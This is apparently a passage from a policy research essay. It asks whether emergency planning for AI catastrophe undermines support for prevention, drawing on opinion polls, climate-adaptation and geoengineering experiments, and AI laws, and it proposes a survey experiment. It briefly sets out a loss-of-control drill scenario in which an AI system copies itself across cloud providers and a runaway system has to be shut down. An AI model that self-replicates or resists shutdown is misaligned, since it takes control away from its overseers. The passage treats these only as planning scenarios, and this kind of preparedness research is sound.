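The simplest reply to all four claims is that prevention sometimes fails. The Singapore Consensus calls incident response necessary "particularly when prevention is difficult", though it acknowledges that preparing for unknown incidents is hard. Thompson campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, which still exist more than forty years later. Anyone who had refused to plan for an accident or a limited attack until abolition would still have no plan. Similarly, a ban on dangerous AI could fail if one company cheated or one thief copied an existing model.

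An emergency plan can also contain prevention. The promise to halt in OpenAI's framework is one example, although OpenAI's leaders decide whether to follow their safety advisers' recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Under that framework, a model that approaches a "yellow line" gets extra safeguards and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on further development or release. Governments could write similar halts into the emergency laws that Chatham House recommends, and companies could file them in Mengesha's registry.

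Preparing for a shutdown may even make prevention easier. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that stopping a runaway system might require shutting down critical infrastructure, and that societies should prepare for the harm this would do. A government whose hospitals can't work without AI will hesitate to switch it off, and developers know that. Howard's reasoning about credible threats applies here, because a threat to shut down a dangerous system is more believable if the hospitals have practised working without it.

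Finally, a drill can reveal that no response would be enough. Val Peterson, who ran American civil defence in the 1950s, organised a series of national exercises. Estimated casualties were 22 million in the 1954 exercise and 56 million, about a third of the population, in the 1956 exercise. In 1957 Peterson concluded that even if every American had a shelter, at least half would die in a surprise attack. He also concluded that there was "no such thing as a nation being prepared for a thermonuclear war", a statement Thompson could quote against civil defence.

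Peterson's conclusion didn't end the programme, and 25 years later Reagan was asking for billions more. That fits Lakoff's observation that failed exercises lead to more exercises. Organisers of an AI drill could guard against this by agreeing beforehand on what would count as failure and what would follow from it. They might, for example, rehearse an AI system copying itself across several cloud providers, and agree that if the participants can't contain it within a day, the government will forbid companies to train systems with that ability until a later drill succeeds. This would give the participants a strong reason to take the exercise seriously.

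## What experiments and surveys show about preparedness talk and support for prevention

If planning for an AI catastrophe makes people resigned to one, reading about an emergency plan should make them less willing to support strict regulation or a pause. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing a plan to a random half of a large group and then asking everyone the same questions. No published experiment seems to have done this for AI, or to have varied how inevitable or how similar to a pandemic a catastrophe sounds. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other messages about AI and from climate research, where a very similar worry dates back more than twenty years.

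### Messages about AI

The closest AI experiment is about jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from a fictitious politician, and a control group read nothing. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, then promised policies to protect workers, much as a preparedness message would pair a forecast of harm with a plan for managing it.

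In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points (margin of error about 2.4 points) and the balanced statement raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6. So the forecast of harm didn't reduce support for government intervention. But "intervention" could equally mean retraining or limits on AI, and support for tougher rules on big technology companies rose only slightly, by about the same amount after the optimistic and pessimistic statements.

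The pessimistic statement also had no significant effect on people's willingness to sign a petition, while the other two lowered it by about three points. When Battiston and colleagues followed up with 2,991 of the participants a couple of months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. A single short statement is a poor proxy for years of official talk about emergencies.

Other experiments tested whether worry about one AI risk displaces worry about another. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people. Headlines about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms such as bias. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open how institutions divide their funding, expertise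 and attention. Emergency planning seems most likely to compete with prevention over these resources.

Reassuring messages may damage support for prevention more than frightening ones do. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which favourable information about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulating it. An emergency plan could have a similar effect if people took it to mean that the danger was under control.

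Research by the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, is relevant to whether people see AI's effects on society as inevitable. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments that included 7,867 US adults and ended in March 2023. An explanation of how people design, test and use AI weakened the belief that AI doesn't need humans to function. In interviews and focus groups, some participants expected AI to take over society. After reading that AI is a data-processing technology without consciousness, they began to describe it as something people can control.

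Fatalism about AI therefore seems fairly easy to reduce, at least during a conversation. But the same message also calmed fears of an AI takeover, so it could reduce support for a pause even while making one seem more achievable. The FrameWorks Institute, which wants the public to pay more attention to bias and discrimination, treats the calming effect as an advantage in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026).

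### What polls show about expecting harm and wanting a pause

Several polls have asked whether people agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites two other polls with the same wording, in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024.

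None of these polls included a version of the statement that left out pandemics, so they can't show whether the comparison increases agreement. It may put some people off, because listing AI alongside other dangers can easily lead people to rank them. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems matter more.

A poll of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 is more useful on resignation. Around half expected companies to develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards", and 64% wanted an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe (Future of Life Institute, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). If exactly half held the first view, at least 14% of the sample held both, because the two shares add up to 114%, and the overlap would be 32% if the two views were unrelated.

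Some people therefore expect weak safeguards and still want a pause. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for such limits, so a poll by a neutral organisation would be stronger evidence for the 64% figure. The overlap calculation also does not cover emergency plans, and people can expect weak safeguards without expecting a catastrophe.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), a university poll, supports the same conclusion. It surveyed 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The figure was 83% among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, and 43% among those who expected it to be very positive. If pessimism usually led to resignation, we would expect the reverse. The poll can't establish cause, though, since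 some people may be pessimistic because they think the government has done too little.

### Adapting to climate change and cutting emissions

In climate policy, prevention is called "mitigation", which means cutting the emissions that warm the planet, and preparedness is called "adaptation", which means coping with the effects, for example by building flood defences. Environmentalists long avoided talking about adaptation because they feared it would weaken support for mitigation.

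There are two main predictions about how preparedness talk affects people. The risk compensation hypothesis is that people who hear about protection feel safer and take less care. The risk salience hypothesis is that hearing about protection reminds people of the danger, so they support prevention more. *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025) reviews several experiments designed to test which effect is stronger.

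Evans and colleagues (2014) asked some survey participants about sea level rise and how their community could adapt to it. These participants were significantly more willing to take steps to cut emissions than those who were not asked. But the questions covered both sea level rise and adaptation, so either topic could have caused the difference.

Carrico and colleagues (2015) wrote mock newspaper articles that presented a farming policy as a way to adapt to climate change, to cut emissions or to save energy. Byfuglien and colleagues report that the adaptation article increased support for both mitigation and adaptation policies. Other climate researchers interpret the same results as showing that only the emissions article increased support for mitigation. On either reading, the adaptation article did not reduce support. Urban and colleagues (2021) ran five experiments in four countries.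 In two of the experiments, thinking about adaptation beforehand improved attitudes to mitigation.

In the summer of 2014, researchers in Britain gave 800 members of an online panel a text about either adaptation or mitigation, which described action by either individuals or the government. They measured six outcomes, including belief in climate change and support for policies to cut emissions. On average, neither the topic nor who should act made a significant difference to any outcome. People who had worried little about climate change beforehand were more supportive of mitigation policies after reading the adaptation text than after the mitigation text, but this effect was weak compared with that of their earlier views. Every participant read one of the texts, so the experiment can't show how reading about adaptation compares with reading nothing.

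Byfuglien and colleagues ran an experiment in 2023 with 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers. A third watched a 90-second video on how cover crops, which protect the soil between harvests, could help their farms withstand climate change. Another third watched a video on how cover crops reduce emissions, and the rest watched no video. The farmers then rated their support for a national agreement to cut farm emissions on a scale from 1 to 7.

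Among the 369 farmers who answered that question, the adaptation video raised support by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Of those who saw it, 75% were in favour, compared with 54% of those who saw no video. The mitigation video raised support by 0.33 points, which wasn't statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the two videos, so any video about climate change might have helped. The videos didn't change the farmers' behaviour, and about 16% of each group later applied for a subsidy to plant cover crops.

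*Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation* (Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel, 2024) reports a German experiment in which 2,182 people received information about climate risks and €10 each to divide between cutting emissions and helping Germany adapt. People shifted money towards adaptation when the information made them see greater short-term risks to Germany, and towards mitigation when it made them see greater long-term risks to the world.

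The German experiment varied the description of the danger and didn't test whether hearing about a plan makes people complacent. Participants also had to take a euro from one purpose to give it to the other, but finance ministries face similar choices. A vivid scenario of an AI attack on the country's hospitals next year might lead a government to spend more on backups and less on an international agreement to limit development.

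### Solar geoengineering as a fallback

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. It resembles an emergency response more closely than flood defences do, because it could bring quick relief without cutting emissions. Many critics oppose even research on it because of moral hazard.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested this with 2,284 Americans. They hid the study's purpose by including texts on abortion and gene editing. They also compared the text on geoengineering with one on cutting emissions and one on racism, to separate the effect of reading about a fallback from the effect of being reminded about climate change.

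| Outcome | Racism text | Emissions text | Geoengineering text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donated to a climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Average donation, out of up to 30 pence | 3.2p | 3.3p | 3.4p |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

None of the differences between the geoengineering and racism texts was statistically significant. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested whether the effects were small enough to ignore, and concluded that all five were within 0.075 of zero on a standardised scale. This is strong evidence against a large effect on attitudes. The evidence is a little weaker for donations, where the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 2.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.9. Only 15% of people donated, so a 2.7-point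 fall would mean losing nearly a fifth of the donors.

Merk and Wagner used a much larger sample, about 340,000 Facebook users, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*. They placed advertisements for a large US environmental group and counted how many people liked its page or signed up for its newsletter. People liked the page about as often when the advertisements presented solar geoengineering as part of "sensible" or "rational" climate policy as when they mentioned only clean technology.

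The newsletter results fit the title less well. Among liberals interested in the environment, 2.06% signed up after an advertisement about cutting emissions, compared with 0.89% to 1.32% after advertisements that discussed solar geoengineering or removing carbon dioxide from the air. Sign-ups also fell among moderates, while the changes among conservatives weren't significant.

Liberals were least likely to sign up after seeing an advertisement that told people not to be distracted by solar geoengineering and asked them to help cut emissions. This may mean that campaigners can lose supporters by mentioning emergency plans, even to criticise them. But the advertisement was about 50% longer than the one on emissions alone, which may be why fewer people signed up. In a separate campaign, an advertisement with nearly the same wording raised the share of moderates who liked the page by a percentage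 point.

In one laboratory game, players invested more in prevention when they also had a fallback, the opposite of moral hazard. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, put 120 students into groups of three that faced an impending disaster. In each round a player received 100 units of game money and could invest any of it in prevention, which protected the whole group. All groups played the same game for the first five rounds, and players invested about 48 units on average. After that, some groups also got a free but imperfect fallback, which they could use after seeing how much prevention the group had bought. Players with the fallback then invested 41.0 units on average, compared with 32.6 for those without it. If the fallback had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time (p = 0.029).

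The rules of the game probably explain much of this. Whichever player wanted the most geoengineering set the level for the whole group, and too much was costly. Players could protect themselves from a reckless partner by investing more in prevention. An AI emergency power might create a similar incentive if people feared its use, for instance if one government could shut down data centres that other countries' hospitals relied on. A stock of backup equipment would not create that incentive.

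### Officials in California, the EU and China

The officials who write AI laws may react differently from the public. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a climate disaster game by Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) in which some participants played citizens and others policymakers. The citizens showed no moral hazard, but the policymakers somewhat expected it. Officials who make the same mistake might needlessly keep quiet about emergency plans.

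In at least one field experiment, in late 2021, researchers sent each of about 7,300 US state legislators one of six emails about AI, with an invitation to a webinar. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories engaged the legislators about as well as expert information. A dramatic pandemic-style scenario might therefore get officials' attention, but interest in a webinar doesn't show that they would vote for a licensing law.

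Laws also provide evidence on whether emergency planning displaces prevention. If it does, governments that adopted emergency measures should have dropped or avoided preventive rules.

| Jurisdiction | Preventive rules | Emergency measures | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Large developers must publish safety policies and follow them | Incident reports | Together, in SB 53 |
| EU | Bans on some uses of AI; developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks | Serious-incident reports | Together, in the AI Act |
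| China | Registration and a security assessment before public release | Monitoring under the national emergency plan, response guidelines, incident reports | Preventive rules from 2023, most emergency measures in 2025 |

All three have adopted emergency measures alongside preventive rules. California comes closest to replacing prevention with emergency measures. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year SB 53 kept incident reporting but left out the shutdown requirement and the release ban.

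However, SB 1047 had also required incident reports, so legislators didn't invent reporting as a replacement. Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and said it could give the public "a false sense of security". Critics of preparedness usually make that complaint about emergency plans rather than preventive laws like SB 1047.

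The EU has considered weakening prevention without offering emergency planning in return. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards weren't ready. China kept its pre-release checks after adding AI to its emergency plan, although those checks have little to do with catastrophe.

This record can't show what effect emergency planning has. A government that worries about AI will probably adopt both preventive and emergency measures, so the two would appear together even if each slightly weakened the other. Nobody can know whether California would have passed a stricter law if incident reporting hadn't been available as a compromise. Industry lobbying, elections and competition with other countries also changed over the same period, and three cases are far too few to separate their effects. Drafts and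 correspondence from the negotiations would be better evidence, especially if they showed a legislator giving up a preventive rule in exchange for an emergency measure.

### What carries over from climate to AI

The climate studies make one strong version of the objection unlikely. Reading briefly about protection doesn't generally make people abandon prevention, and it sometimes reminds them why prevention matters. There is no obvious reason for AI to be completely different. The gap between attitudes and behaviour probably applies to AI too, since the Norwegian farmers changed their answers but not what they planted, and few people in the study of AI and jobs followed a link to sign a petition.

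The climate findings may not carry over to AI for other reasons too. People can already see floods and heatwaves, so talk of adaptation connects climate change to places they know. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so a plan for one might sound either more alarming or more like science fiction. Opinions on climate change are also long-held and tied to political parties, while AI regulation divided Americans less than any other issue in the Annenberg poll. Messages about AI could therefore have larger effects, though the effects in the study of AI and jobs didn't last.

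The costs of prevention also fall on different people for climate change and AI. Cutting emissions can mean more expensive petrol or fewer flights, so voters have a selfish reason to welcome an alternative. A pause in frontier AI would cost most voters little at first but would cost developers a great deal. Any temptation to use emergency plans as an excuse not to pause is therefore likely to be strongest inside AI companies, and none of these experiments included their executives.

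None of the climate experiments varied whether the disaster sounded inevitable. Planning to adapt to climate change doesn't imply that prevention has failed, because some further warming is certain whatever governments do. But saying that an AI catastrophe is "a question of when" suggests that prevention will eventually fail.

### An experiment that would test the objection

A better experiment would vary three things independently, which gives eight versions of a text:

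- Half the participants would read about an emergency plan with drills, shutdown powers and hospital backups. The others would read something equally long and neutral about AI.
- Half would read that an AI catastrophe could happen, and half that one will happen sooner or later.
- Half would read a comparison with pandemics.

All participants would first read the same description of the danger, so that the plan wouldn't be the only reminder of it. Afterwards, the researchers could measure support for slowing AI development and for banning smarter-than-human AI, using the seven-point questions in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). They should also offer participants a real choice, such as whether to donate part of their payment to a group that campaigns for a pause.

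Participants would also answer four questions, one for each claim about preparedness. First, they would estimate the chance of a catastrophe and say whether anyone could prevent it. Second, they would say who should act and who should pay. Third, they would divide a public budget between prevention, emergency response and unrelated purposes, so that they could give more to prevention without giving less to emergency response, or the reverse. Fourth, they would decide whether a company should release a risky new model.

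The sample would have to be large. Suppose the researchers want to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, about a third of the effect of the adaptation video in Norway. With *N* people split into two equal halves, the standard error of the difference is 2/√*N* standard deviations. An experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 times its standard error, so

0.1 = 2.8 × 2/√*N*, which gives *N* ≈ 3,100.

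Testing whether the emergency plan has a different effect when the catastrophe sounds inevitable would require comparing two differences, which doubles the standard error and raises the required sample to about 12,500 people. In the study of AI and jobs, 26% of participants answered the later survey. The same share here would leave about 3,300 people, just enough to check whether the main effects last.

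If describing the catastrophe as inevitable lowered support for a pause but presenting an emergency plan didn't, governments could keep their plans and stop saying "when, not if". If the plan lowered support even when the catastrophe was described as only possible, the objection would be much more serious, and governments would have to consider announcing preventive rules and emergency plans together.

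Frontier developers have too few executives for an experiment like this, so researchers would have to study their release decisions instead. Officials are easier to reach because they already take part in drills. Organisers could ask a random half to divide an imaginary AI safety budget before the drill and the other half afterwards. With 200 officials, this could detect only fairly large effects, of about 0.4 standard deviations. To detect smaller ones, several governments would need to use the same questions and pool their results.
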